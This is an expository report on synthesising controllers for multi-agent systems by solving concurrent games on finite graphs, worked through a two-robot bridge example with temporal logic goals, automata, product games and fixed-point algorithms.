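# Synthesising controllers for multi-agent systems by solving concurrent games on finite graphs

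## What a concurrent game on a finite graph is, and what solving one means

A concurrent game on a finite graph is a mathematical model of several agents that act at the same time. Each node of the graph, called a state, is a situation the system can be in. In each state, every agent chooses an action, the combined choices determine the next state, and this repeats forever. Each agent has a goal, such as reaching a certain place or avoiding a collision, and every infinite run of the game either meets that goal or fails it. Computer scientists use these games to design controllers. A strategy is a rule for how an agent acts, and a strategy that needs only a bounded record of the past can run as a program on a robot or in a network protocol.

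The idea goes back to the late 1950s, when the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of automatically constructing a circuit from a statement of how its outputs should relate to its inputs. *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (Almagor, Alur and Bansal, 2018) traces synthesis, the automatic construction of systems from specifications, to this problem. Because the circuit must meet its specification whatever inputs it receives, the problem is a game between a system and its environment. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1997; full version 2002) extended this game from two sides to any number. The logics then used for verification could express that all runs of a system have some property, or that at least one does, but not that one component can bring the property about whatever the other components do. To give such statements a precise meaning,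 the paper defined the concurrent game structure, in which each component, and the environment too, is an agent with choices of its own.

### Two robots at a bridge

Robots A and B wait at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. At each step, each robot chooses to go or to wait. If only one goes, it crosses, but if both go, they crash. The game has five states and ten transitions.

| State | Who has a choice | Where the choices lead | Transitions |
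|---|---|---|---|
| both waiting | A and B | both wait: both waiting; only A goes: A across; only B goes: B across; both go: crash | 4 |
| A across | B | B waits: A across; B goes: both across | 2 |
| B across | A | A waits: B across; A goes: both across | 2 |
| both across | nobody | both across | 1 |
| crash | nobody | crash | 1 |

In general, a concurrent game structure has a finite set of states, a finite set of agents 1, …, k, a non-empty finite set Actᵢ(s) of available actions for each agent i and state s, and a transition function δ. A joint move at s consists of one available action for each agent. For every state s and joint move (a₁, …, aₖ) at s, δ gives the next state δ(s, a₁, …, aₖ). An agent with nothing to decide still has one action, here "wait", so a joint move always exists. The number of transitions is the sum, over all states, of the product |Act₁(s)| × … × |Actₖ(s)|, which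 for the bridge is 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10. Many authors write "player" for agent, "move vector" or "action profile" for joint move, and "computation" for an infinite run.

Alur and colleagues' first example closely resembles the bridge. Two processes each hold a variable that starts as false, and each may switch its own variable to true once. The game has four states and nine transitions. It needs no crash state, because the processes can switch at the same moment without harm.

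A game is turn-based if in every state at most one agent has more than one action. On the bridge, four of the five states satisfy this condition, and only *both waiting* makes the game concurrent, because there neither robot sees the other's choice before making its own. If B could react to A within the same step, it would have four actions instead of two: go regardless, wait regardless, copy A, or do the opposite of A. The states and possible runs would stay the same, but B could be sure of a safe crossing by doing the opposite of A and, if A went first, following at the next step. Alur and colleagues make the same point with their two processes. Specifying a game therefore requires stating who chooses what, and with what knowledge, as well as drawing the states and arrows.

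### Plays, strategies and memory

A play is an infinite sequence of states in which some joint move leads from each state to the next. Plays never end, so *crash* and *both across* lead back to themselves. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) defends this convention with the example of a hydroelectric dam that must meet every request for power. No system runs forever, but nobody can say in advance how many requests the dam will receive, and infinite plays remove the need to specify a number.

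A history is a finite beginning of a play. A strategy for agent i is a function that assigns to every history h an action available to i in the last state of h. Once every agent has a strategy and the starting state is fixed, exactly one play results. If only the members of a coalition have fixed their strategies, a set of plays remains possible, one for each way the other agents may behave. The coalition's strategies are winning for a goal if every play in this set meets the goal.

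*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, by Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, defines histories to include states but not actions, because agents in a distributed system often see only the effects of what others do. An agent may thus notice something unexpected without knowing who caused it. Almagor and colleagues include the actions in histories. The choice makes no difference in the bridge example, because the four joint moves in *both waiting* lead to four different states.

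Strategies in this general sense are infinite objects, and there are infinitely many of them, since "wait n times, then go" is a different strategy for every n. The simplest strategies are memoryless, meaning that the action depends only on the current state. Robot A has a choice in just two states, *both waiting* and *B across*, so it has only four pure memoryless strategies. Finite-memory strategies lie between these extremes. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) describes the memory as a machine with finitely many memory states, a starting state and an update rule applied after each step of the game. The next action depends on the memory state and the current game state, and a machine that chooses actions this way is a controller.

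A variant of the bridge game shows when memory is necessary. Once both robots have crossed, they are again at opposite ends, so let *both across* lead back to *both waiting* for the return trip. This shuttle game also has ten transitions, but its plays can go on forever. Suppose the robots must take turns going first. A pure memoryless strategy always gives the same action in *both waiting*, so the same robot would go first in every round. One bit of memory is enough. It records whose turn it is and flips whenever the game visits *A across* or *B across*. In *both waiting*, the robot whose turn it is goes while the other waits, and the other follows in the next step.

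All these strategies are pure, meaning that they give a definite action after every history. A randomised strategy gives a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its action from these probabilities. If both robots toss a fair coin for as long as both are waiting in the original game, each of the four joint moves has probability 1/4 at every step, and the game ends in *crash* with probability 1/3. Randomisation cannot replace the bit of memory in the shuttle game. For each robot to go first in some rounds without memory, both would have to go with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The probability that both go at once would then be positive and the same in every round, so over infinitely many rounds a crash would have probability one. Bouyer and colleagues consider only pure strategies, as does Bruyère (2017) in *Computer aided synthesis*, a survey of turn-based games.

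### Goals that a play meets or fails

An objective represents an agent's goal as a set of plays. The agent wins if the play is in the set and loses otherwise. A concurrent game consists of a concurrent game structure and one objective for each agent. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) uses six families of objectives, which cover most of those studied in the theory. In the table, T is a set of states.

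| Goal | A play meets it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | some state of T occurs at least once | A gets across: T = {A across, both across} |
| Safety | no state of T ever occurs | no collision: T = {crash} |
| Büchi | some state of T occurs infinitely often | shuttle game, the rounds never stop: T = {both across} |
| Co-Büchi | the states of T occur only finitely often | shuttle game, from some round on B never crosses ahead of A: T = {B across} |
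| Parity | each state carries a number, its priority, and the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even | shuttle game, the rounds never stop and from some round on A always goes first |
| Muller | the set of states that occur infinitely often is on a given list | shuttle game, each robot goes first infinitely often |

The examples for the last four rows need the shuttle game because in the original game every play changes state at most twice and then stays in one state. Reachability and safety depend on every state of the play, whereas the other four goals depend only on the states that recur infinitely often.

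Unintended plays can meet goals as simple as these. For example, a play that ends in *crash* meets the co-Büchi goal in the table, since B never again crosses ahead of A. The parity goal excludes such plays. It gives *crash* and *B across* priority 1, *both across* priority 2, and the remaining two states priority 3. If the robots crash, or if B goes first infinitely often, the smallest recurring priority is 1 and the play fails. If the game gets stuck in *both waiting* or *A across*, the smallest recurring priority is 3 and the play also fails. The smallest recurring priority is 2 only if the rounds continue forever and B goes first finitely often. The list for the Muller goal has a single entry, the set of all states except *crash*, and the one-bit controller described above meets this goal.

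Parity goals include Büchi goals (priority 0 for T, 1 elsewhere) and co-Büchi goals (priority 1 for T, 2 elsewhere). A Muller goal can express any parity goal by listing all sets of states whose smallest priority is even. Bertrand and colleagues use the largest recurring priority where Bouyer and colleagues use the smallest. The two conventions are equivalent, because replacing each priority p by 2d − p, where d is the highest priority, turns one into the other. The opposite of a goal in any of the six families also belongs to one of the six. The plays that fail a reachability goal are those that meet a safety goal, Büchi and co-Büchi goals are likewise opposites, and adding one to every priority turns a parity goal into its opposite. This is useful when one side's only aim is to stop the other.

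Yes-or-no goals of this sort are called "qualitative", as opposed to quantitative goals, which attach a cost or a payoff to each play. *Introduction* (Fijalkow, 2026), the opening chapter of the published edition of *Games on Graphs*, uses the word in this sense. In work on games with chance, a qualitative question instead asks whether an agent can win with probability one, or with probability above zero.

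### Three questions for a designer

To solve a game is to answer a question about its strategies. A designer of a multi-agent system may have any of these in mind:

1. Can all agents succeed together, so that a single play meets every agent's goal?
2. Can a team succeed against the rest, with strategies that meet the team's goal whatever the other agents do?
3. Is there a plan that no agent wants to leave, that is, a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy?

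On the bridge, if each robot's goal is to get across, the answer to question 1 is yes, because A can go while B waits, and then B can go. With pure strategies, answering question 1 means searching the graph for a suitable path, since the agents together control every transition. Question 1 is also an extreme case of question 2. Alur and colleagues write ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ in front of a goal to express that the coalition C can enforce it. The formula holds for the coalition of all agents when some play meets the goal, and for the empty coalition when every play does. Checking the formula for the empty coalition is ordinary verification of a system with no choices left to make, so a game is indispensable only for the coalitions in between.

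Question 2 treats the other agents as opponents. That is the right assumption for weather or an attacker, but a doubtful one for agents with their own goals. Robot B, for example, wants to cross the bridge and has no interest in blocking A for its own sake. Bhaduri observes that when agents have separate goals, a winning strategy is too strong a requirement and seldom exists. Bruyère describes how the synthesis problem then changes from computing a winning strategy for one side to computing an equilibrium for all agents.

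Chatterjee and Henzinger's *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* classifies graph games as turn-based or concurrent, deterministic or stochastic, and zero-sum or not. The bridge is concurrent, and it is deterministic because a joint move from a given state always leads to the same next state. In question 2 it is also zero-sum, because one side wins exactly when the other loses.

Each of the three questions can be answered in several forms. Bertrand and colleagues distinguish deciding whether a side can win from a given state, computing all the states from which it can win, and constructing a strategy that does so. Theorists mostly measure the difficulty of the decision problem, while a designer needs the strategy. For turn-based games in which memoryless strategies suffice, constructing a strategy is not much harder than deciding whether one exists. At a state where the side can win and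 chooses the move, one can delete half of the outgoing transitions and decide the game again. If the side still wins, a good transition is among those that remain; if not, it is among the deleted ones. Repeating this halving at each such state yields a complete strategy after roughly n · log(m/n) runs of the decision procedure, for n states and m transitions.

### How to measure the difficulty

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by the worst-case time or memory an algorithm needs to answer them, as a function of the input size n. For a concurrent game, the input is usually the full list of transitions and a description of the goals.

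| Class | Questions it contains |
|---|---|
| P | an algorithm can answer them in time polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ |
| NP | an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take longer |
| PSPACE | an algorithm can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs |
| EXPTIME | an algorithm can answer them in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ |
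| 2EXPTIME | an algorithm can answer them in doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ |

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. For n = 20, n² is 400 and 2ⁿ is about a million, while 2 to the power 2ⁿ has more than 315,000 digits. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. An NP-complete question therefore has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP. By a classical theorem, questions complete for EXPTIME or 2EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, however much time and memory it uses.

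These labels describe the worst case, and Brice warns that they don't fully reflect how hard a problem is in practice. Programmers often use exponential-time algorithms even when polynomial ones exist, because the polynomial ones can be cumbersome to implement or slow on small inputs.

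## From a written specification to a game, and from a strategy to a controller

So far every goal has been a condition on the states of a finished graph. Designers start before the graph exists, with machines, a setting and a few sentences about what each machine should achieve. Almagor and colleagues divide such a specification into the objectives of the individual agents and a description of how the agents interact. Six steps lead from there to running programs.

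1. Model the agents and their surroundings as a concurrent game structure, and label each state with the basic facts that hold in it.
2. Write each agent's goal as a formula about those facts.
3. Translate each formula into a deterministic automaton, a small machine that follows a play and keeps track of the goal.
4. Combine the model and the automata into one larger game, called the product.
5. Solve the product game.
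6. Convert each agent's strategy into a finite-state controller.

Software can carry out steps 3 to 6. The designer does steps 1 and 2, and no algorithm can determine whether the model and the formulas match what the designer intended.

### Writing the goals down

The bridge example needs only two facts, a for "A is across" and b for "B is across". The state *A across* carries the label {a}, *B across* carries {b}, and *both across* carries {a, b}. The labels of *both waiting* and *crash* are empty. Every play gives an infinite sequence of labels, called its trace.

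Goals are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines facts with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and a few operators about the future.

| Operator | Written | It holds at a position of the trace if |
|---|---|---|
| next | X φ | φ holds at the next position |
| eventually | F φ | φ holds now or at some later position |
| always | G φ | φ holds now and at every later position |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that |

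A play meets a goal if the goal's formula holds at the first position of the play's trace. Operators can be nested, so G F t means that t holds infinitely often, and F G t means that t holds at every position from some point on. If t is true exactly in the states of a set T, we can write four of the goals from the previous section as formulas: reachability is F t, safety is G ¬t, Büchi is G F t and co-Büchi is F G ¬t.

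*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of specification for a group of servers that hold copies of the same data. Each server can keep serving clients or switch to "gossiping", which means exchanging updates. A gossiping server returns to its clients once another server gossips too. Each server's goal is to gossip infinitely often, written G F ¬s, where s means "this server is serving clients".

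Suppose robot A should cross the bridge before robot B. We can write this as ¬b U a, which means that B is not across until A is. The formula holds if A goes first, and fails if B goes first, the robots crash, or they wait forever. In the last two cases, a never becomes true. The formula would also hold if both robots arrived in the same step, but the bridge makes this impossible.

The sentence "B does not cross before A" sounds almost the same but uses a different operator, weak until, written ¬b W a. Weak until does not require a ever to happen, so a crash or waiting forever satisfies the formula. A designer who chose W could therefore get a controller that meets the specification but never lets A cross.

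LTLf is a version of the logic over finite runs, for tasks that end. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) describes a controller that must bring about a finite trace satisfying the formula, and may then stop. The operators are the same, but some formulas change their meaning. On a finite trace, G F t and F G t both mean only that t holds at the last position. A safety goal on its own becomes trivial, since a controller that starts in a safe state can stop at once. Finite runs therefore suit tasks such as crossing the bridge once, while a patrol or a server needs infinite runs.

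### An automaton for each goal

Robot A's goal is ¬b U a, and robot B's goal is F b, to get across at some point. Both can succeed only in plays that end in *both across*, but that state does not record which robot went first. An automaton with three states records this. It starts in *undecided* and reads the labels of the play in order. A label that contains a takes it to *A first*, a label that contains b but not a takes it to *B first*, and an empty label leaves it where it is. It never leaves *A first* or *B first*. A's goal holds if and only if the automaton reaches *A first*. The same automaton works for the weak-until version of A's goal, except that staying in *undecided* forever also counts as success.

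On this small graph, A crosses first exactly if the play visits *A across*, so checking for that visit would be enough. The automaton does not rely on this property, and it works for any model that uses the labels a and b.

Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic parity automaton, whose states carry priorities as in a parity goal. For goals over finite runs, the automaton is simpler because success means reaching an accepting state. In both cases, the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For finite runs, *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) cites a 2013 result by De Giacomo and Vardi for this bound.

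The automaton must be deterministic, so that the labels read so far determine its current state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions for the same label, and it accepts if some sequence of choices gives an accepting run. To check F G ¬t, for example, it can guess the moment after which t never holds again. In a game, the other agents could wait for the guess and then make t true once more. The guess would be wrong even though the play might still meet the goal. Gutierrez and colleagues' software first builds a nondeterministic automaton from the formula and then makes it deterministic, and much of the growth in size can occur in this second step.

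### The product game

Let the game have a set of states S and agents 1, …, k, and let Qᵢ be the set of states of the automaton for agent i's goal. A state of the product is a tuple (s, q₁, …, qₖ) with s ∈ S and each qᵢ ∈ Qᵢ. The agents' actions and their effect on s are the same as in the original game. After each joint move, every automaton reads the label of the new game state and updates its own state. Agent i wins a play if the i-th automaton accepts.

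Gutierrez and colleagues prove that, for any choice of strategies, an agent meets its formula in the original game if and only if it meets its parity goal in the product. The two games therefore have the same Nash equilibria. Bouyer and colleagues use the same kind of product for concurrent games in which an automaton defines one agent's objective.

B's goal F b needs no automaton, because it is a reachability goal with the target {*B across*, *both across*}. The bridge therefore needs only the automaton for A, and the product has 5 × 3 = 15 states. Six of them can occur in a play:

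| Game state | Automaton state | A's goal | B's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| both waiting | undecided | open | open |
| A across | A first | met | open |
| B across | B first | out of reach | met |
| both across | A first | met | met |
| both across | B first | out of reach | met |
| crash | undecided | out of reach | out of reach |

The other nine are contradictions, such as *A across* with *B first*. The only real change is that *both across* now has two copies, which raises the number of transitions from 10 to 11. Under Gutierrez and colleagues' definition, eight product states are reachable instead of six, because the automata read the label of the state that the game is leaving and so run one step behind.

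### Reading off the controllers

How to solve the product depends on which of the designer's three questions is being asked. If a single agent must achieve a finite-run goal whatever its environment does, it faces a reachability game. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes the standard method, which starts from the accepting states and works backwards to find all states from which the agent can force a win. The two robots can cooperate, so it is enough to search for a path to a state in which both goals hold. The only such state is *both across* with *A first*, and the path to it takes two joint moves. A goes while B waits, and then B goes.

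A strategy for the product assigns an action to each product state, so a robot running it has to know both the current game state and the current automaton state. Its sensors supply the game state. It tracks the automaton state by running the automaton on the labels as they arrive, so the automaton serves as the controller's memory. This tracking always works because a deterministic automaton reaches exactly one state on each history.

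For the bridge, the result is this pair of controllers:

| Game state | A's controller | B's controller |
|---|---|---|
| both waiting | go | wait |
| A across | wait | go |
| B across | go | wait |
| both across, crash | wait | wait |

The row for *B across* is never used while both robots follow the plan, but it is there because a strategy must give an action after every history. No entry depends on the automaton state, so the controllers don't need the automaton, which was necessary only for finding the plan.

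General constructions produce much larger controllers. In Gutierrez and colleagues' construction, a controller's memory holds the current state of the product, the position in the agreed play, and a flag recording which agent, if any, has departed from that play. The flag matters for equilibria, in which the other agents respond to a defector. It records only agents whose goals fail in the agreed play, since nobody else could gain by departing. On the bridge both goals succeed, so the flag has a single value. The product has six states and the agreed play has three positions (A goes, B goes, nothing more happens), so the construction yields 6 × 3 = 18 memory states. The play passes through only three of them, and a controller with one memory state is enough.

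Controllers can need even more memory when goals are over finite runs. In *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (2020), where goals are formulas of a related logic, each controller runs one machine for the agreed play and, in parallel, one for every agent that might defect. The controller's size is the product of the machines' sizes.

### A patrol that needs memory

Other goals require memory. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, a survey of how complex strategies need to be, gives a small example that amounts to a patrol. A robot stands at a centre point, from which it can visit a place on the left or a place on the right before it returns. It should visit both infinitely often, written G F l and G F r, where l means "at the left place" and r means "at the right place". A pure memoryless strategy always picks the same side at the centre, so the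 robot never visits the other.

The six steps produce the necessary memory automatically. An automaton for this goal can have three states, *left is due*, *right is due* and *round complete*, and it accepts if it completes infinitely many rounds. Its product with the graph has nine states, five of them reachable. Two of these five are at the centre, one with left due and one with right due. In the product, the memoryless strategy of going to the side that is due is enough. On the original graph, this strategy becomes a controller with two memory states that alternates between left and right. The memory bit that the robots needed in the shuttle game arises in the same way.

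Memory of this kind depends on the facts observed along the way, not on the graph. Randour reports that for the goal of seeing two things infinitely often, the same two-state memory works on every finite graph, even against an opponent. Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove proved more generally that a single finite memory of this kind suffices on all graphs, including infinite ones, exactly when a finite automaton can express the goal.

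Chance can replace the memory here. If the robot tosses a coin at every visit to the centre, it visits both places infinitely often with probability one, and unlike the shuttle robots, it has no other robot to collide with. However, the gaps between visits can be much longer. The alternating controller returns to each place every four steps, while the coin-tossing robot, after visiting the left place, picks left another ten times in a row with probability 1/1024. Over an infinite patrol, gaps of that length occur with probability one.

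### Computed together, run separately

The procedure outputs one controller per agent. A single computation produces them all, using the full model and every agent's goals. The controllers then run on separate machines and need not exchange messages about their plans. Each can rely on the others because they all come from the same solution.

The controllers do need to observe the game. In Gutierrez and colleagues' framework, every controller reads the joint move, which includes every agent's action, after each step. But in the bridge example, A needs no information about B, and B only needs to see whether A is across.

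In the shuttle game, one missed observation can make a pair of correct controllers fail, and which goal fails depends on which robot missed it. Each robot keeps its own copy of the bit that records whose turn it is, and the two copies must agree. Suppose A has just gone first, so B is due next, and one robot fails to register the change. If A misses it, A's bit still marks its own turn, so both robots go in the next round and crash. If B misses it, B's bit still marks A's turn, so each robot waits for the other forever.

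The central computation also requires someone who knows every agent's goal. Nayak's doctoral thesis, *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), develops an alternative in which the components negotiate. Each component computes what it needs from the others to reach its own goal, and tries to leave them as much freedom as possible. The components exchange these requirements and refine them until they are compatible, and then each chooses its own strategy within the resulting contract. Nayak applies the method to robots that work alongside people. The robot adapts to the person where it can and asks for cooperation only when it has to. The components still need a shared model of how they interact.

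### When the model is wrong

Nayak defines the synthesis problem as finding a controller that meets the specification when it runs in parallel with a given plant, which is the model of the physical system. The controller is therefore not guaranteed to meet the specification if the physical system behaves differently from the plant.

Two controllers for robot B show how much the choice can matter. The watching controller waits until it detects that A is across, then sends B onto the bridge. The counting controller waits one step and then sends B, without checking where A is. In the model they produce the same play. If A starts one step late, the counting controller sends B onto the bridge together with A and they crash, while the watching controller waits a little longer. If A breaks down halfway, the watching controller waits forever, so the robots miss both goals but do not collide.

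If a strategy wins against everything the other agents can do in the model, it also wins when the real agents can do less, provided the controlled agent's own actions work as modelled. It may fail if the others can do something the model leaves out. The plan for the bridge gives a weaker guarantee, because it assumes that both robots run the controllers from the same solution. If B's owner installs different software that makes B go first, the robots will crash even if the model is accurate, because A goes at the same moment.

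Nayak studies ways to make controllers depend less rigidly on the model. One is a controller that checks conditions on the actual plant while it runs and decides accordingly, so that the same controller can work for several plants. Another is a version of temporal logic for reasoning precisely about what a controller still achieves when its assumptions partly fail. The designer still has to decide which failures to consider.

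### How simple a controller can be

Small controllers are easier to understand, cheaper to build and easier to check, so it makes sense to look for the smallest one that works. Researchers usually measure size by the number of memory states. The two bridge controllers each have one, which is the minimum. Randour argues that this measure can overstate or understate how complex a controller is.

A memoryless strategy can still be large, because in this format it is a table with one entry per state. For example, if a robot has to reach the centre of a square grid from any cell, the table grows with the area of the grid. But a few tests on the robot's coordinates determine the right move on a grid of any size, so a decision tree that applies those tests in sequence stays small.

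Conversely, a strategy with many memory states can be easy to implement. Randour's example is a system that must charge for N steps, perform a task, and repeat this forever. As a finite-state machine this takes N + 1 memory states, one for each value of the count, while a programmer would use a single counter variable.

Researchers have tried several other formats, such as machines with built-in counters, decision trees, short programs and neural networks. Neural networks perform well but are hard to interpret and verify, a serious drawback when the purpose of synthesis is a proof of correctness. There is no general theory yet for comparing these formats, so a claim that a goal needs a certain amount of memory is reliable for finite-state machines but only a rough guide to how complex the software has to be.

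### One strategy per goal

Each new goal adds an automaton that multiplies the number of states in the product, and changing any goal means building and solving the product again. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study a way to avoid this for a single system with several goals on one graph. They compute a strategy for each goal independently of the others. At run time, a scheduler without access to the graph or the goals chooses which strategy makes each move.

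Simple ways of taking turns between strategies can fail. For example, an office robot in a corridor may need to visit the room at each end, using one strategy that always heads left and another that always heads right. If the strategies alternate, the robot steps back and forth in the middle and reaches neither room. If a scheduler draws the next strategy at random, the robot reaches both rooms with probability one. Avni and colleagues prove that every deterministic scheduler fails for some graph and some pair of strategies.

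Random scheduling is still not enough for arbitrary strategies. A strategy can meet the goal of visiting a place infinitely often while making its visits exponentially rarer over time. Alone it succeeds, but when another strategy keeps interrupting, it may miss almost all of its rare opportunities. Avni and colleagues therefore look for rules that every strategy follows, fixed before anyone knows the graph or the goals. How much a strategy must know at run time depends on the kind of goal:

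| Goal | What each strategy must know or do |
|---|---|
| Büchi | nothing about the scheduler; finite memory is enough |
| Co-Büchi | whether it made the last move itself |
| Parity | which strategy made the last move |
| Safety | which next states the other strategies regard as safe |

For co-Büchi goals, each strategy randomly picks a path that leads into a cycle acceptable for its own goal, and picks again whenever another strategy makes a move that does not fit the path. With probability one, the chosen paths eventually agree. Safety is harder because one bad move is final. The strategies must share which moves are safe, and whichever has control chooses a move that is safe for all of them. This works if every path that is still acceptable for each goal separately is also still acceptable for all of them together.

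These results cover graphs without opponents, and the liveness rules assume that every state can be reached from every other. The guarantee holds only with probability one, whereas solving the product gives certainty. The time until the strategies settle is probably exponential in the size of the system. However, a designer can add or replace a goal in a running system and, at least for Büchi and co-Büchi goals, keep all the other strategies unchanged.

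## When one team must succeed whatever the others do

The strategies that Avni and colleagues combine at run time have no opponent, but most controllers have neighbours they do not control. A designer who cannot predict these neighbours can require a coalition of agents to meet its goal whatever the other agents do. The game is then zero-sum, with the other agents treated as a single opponent. The coalition's strategy also works if those agents are friendly, because it works against every behaviour.

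Alur and colleagues' alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses such a guarantee with the operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F a means that robot A can get across whatever B does. These operators can be nested. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (a and b) means that A alone can keep the game forever in states from which the two robots together could still both get across. This holds in every state except *crash*, because A can wait forever.

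An algorithm checks a nested formula from the inside out. It computes the set of states where the inner formula holds, treats membership in that set as a basic fact, and moves on to the next operator. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, and most of it goes to solving one zero-sum game for each occurrence of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩.

### Growing the set of winning states

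Suppose a coalition C wants to reach a target set T. For any set X of states, let Pre(X) be the set of states in which C has a joint action that leads into X whatever actions the other agents choose. The algorithm starts with W₀ = T and repeats

Wₖ₊₁ = T ∪ Pre(Wₖ)

until nothing changes. The sets only grow, so this takes at most as many rounds as there are states. The final set W satisfies W = T ∪ Pre(W), which makes it a fixed point of the rule, and it is the smallest one.

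For robot A alone, with the goal of getting across, the computation is short:

| Round | States in the set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *A across*, *both across* | these are the target |
| 1 | also *B across* | A goes, and B has no action that could interfere |
| 2 | no change | *both waiting* fails the test |

In *both waiting*, neither of A's actions works against every action by B. If A goes, B can go too and they crash, and if A waits, B can wait too and nothing changes. A can therefore be certain of crossing from three of the five states, not including the starting state. If both robots form the coalition and the target is *both across*, the set grows to four states, with *both waiting* added in round 2.

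The computation also produces a strategy. For each state that joins in round k, the algorithm records the joint action that qualified it to join. That action always leads to a state from an earlier round, so the play reaches T in at most k steps. The strategy is pure and memoryless, and each member of the coalition can play its part without exchanging messages.

From any state outside W, the other agents can answer each joint action of the coalition with a reply that keeps the play outside W. So for every pure strategy of the coalition, the others have a behaviour that avoids T forever, and the algorithm therefore misses no winning state.

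If the algorithm keeps a counter for each joint action of the coalition, it looks at each transition only once, so it runs in time linear in the size of the game table. Bouyer and colleagues list the problem as P-complete, which suggests that parallel computers can't speed it up dramatically.

For a safety goal, the algorithm instead starts with all states outside the forbidden set and repeatedly deletes those from which the coalition cannot keep the system in the remaining set. If A's only goal is to avoid *crash*, the algorithm deletes nothing, and A wins from the other four states by waiting.

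### Goals that must come true again and again

For a Büchi goal, the coalition has to reach T and afterwards still be able to reach it again. The algorithm nests one fixed point inside another:

1. Let Y be the set of all states.
2. Keep only those states of T from which the coalition can force the next state to be in Y.
3. Grow the set from which the coalition can force a visit to one of the states kept in step 2.
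4. If this set is smaller than Y, make it the new Y and return to step 2. Otherwise Y is the answer.

In the shuttle game, where *both across* leads back to *both waiting*, suppose A alone tries to visit *both across* infinitely often. The first pass gives {*both across*, *B across*}, the states from which A can force one visit. *A across* is excluded because B can refuse to follow. The second pass checks whether the game stays in this set after the visit. It doesn't, because the next state is *both waiting*, so the set becomes empty and A can't force infinitely many visits from any state. The two robots together can do so from every state except *crash*, and for them the algorithm stops after confirming the first set it finds.

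For n states and m transitions, there are at most n passes, each taking time linear in m, so the total time is of order n · m. Co-Büchi goals are the dual case. Parity goals need another level of nesting for each priority, and Chatterjee and Henzinger give the running time of the classical algorithm as n^(e−1) · m for e priorities.

Wiesław Zielonka's version of this algorithm is recursive and works on turn-based games between two sides. *Concurrent Multi-Player Parity Games* (Malvone, Murano and Sorrentino, 2016) describes it with the convention that the largest recurring priority decides the winner. The algorithm removes the states with the largest priority, along with all states from which the side that this priority favours can force a visit to them. It then solves the smaller game that remains. If the other side wins nowhere in the smaller game, the favoured side wins everywhere in the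 original game. Otherwise, the other side also wins from every state where it can force the play into the region it wins. The algorithm removes all of those states from the original game and solves what is left. Malvone and colleagues report that this method does best in practice on randomly generated games, although its worst case is exponential in the number of priorities.

### A state that neither side wins

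Now let B be the coalition, whose only aim is to stop A getting across. This is a safety goal, and the candidate states are *both waiting*, *B across* and *crash*. The algorithm deletes *B across* because A can cross from there. It then deletes *both waiting* because if B waits, A can go, and if B goes, A can wait and cross at the next step. This leaves only *crash*.

So A wins from three states and B from one. Neither robot has a winning strategy from *both waiting*, because B needs to do the same as A, A needs to do the opposite of B, and each must choose without seeing the other's choice.

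Matching pennies is the simplest example of this situation. Two agents simultaneously show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The game graph needs only a starting state, two final states and four transitions. After any of the four joint moves, the losing agent would have won by showing the other side, so neither agent has a pure winning strategy.

This cannot happen in a turn-based game. In a state outside the set W that the reachability algorithm computes for a coalition, either the coalition moves and all its actions lead outside W, or an opponent moves and at least one of its actions does. The opponents can therefore stay outside W without guessing, so they have a winning strategy from every state that the coalition does not win. A game in which one of the two sides always has a winning strategy is called determined. Donald Martin proved in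 1975 that turn-based games without chance are determined for a very large class of goals, which includes all six families in this report.

Games with simultaneous choices can still be determined. Suppose a traffic light at the bridge gives A priority, so that if both robots go, A crosses and B stays put. A then wins from *both waiting* by going. Avni and Murra (2026) prove a more general result in *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, for games in which agents with limited budgets bid for control at each step. The highest bidder chooses the next state and pays the others. If a fixed order of priority settles ties in each state, and another fixed order settles who gets any leftover coins, one of the two coalitions always has a pure winning strategy. The result can fail when tie-breaking is less orderly. In their counterexample, four agents with one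 coin each form two pairs, and neither pair has a joint bid that wins against all four possible bids of the other pair.

### Letting the opponent move second

Avni and Murra also describe a standard way to replace a concurrent game by a turn-based one with two artificial players, often called Eve and Adam. In each state s, Eve picks a joint action for the whole coalition, and the game moves to an intermediate state that records s and her choice. Adam sees this choice and picks the actions of the remaining agents, and the transition function then gives the next state. For A on the bridge, the new game has 12 states: the original five, two intermediate states each for *both waiting* and *B across*, and one each for the other three.

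Adam sees the coalition's choice before he replies, which the real opponents cannot do, but this makes no difference if the coalition uses a pure strategy. A winning strategy must succeed against every possible behaviour, including one that happens to give the most damaging reply at every step. The real opponents could therefore produce by luck any play that Adam can bring about by looking. Eve has a winning strategy in the turn-based game if and only if the coalition has a pure winning strategy in the concurrent game.

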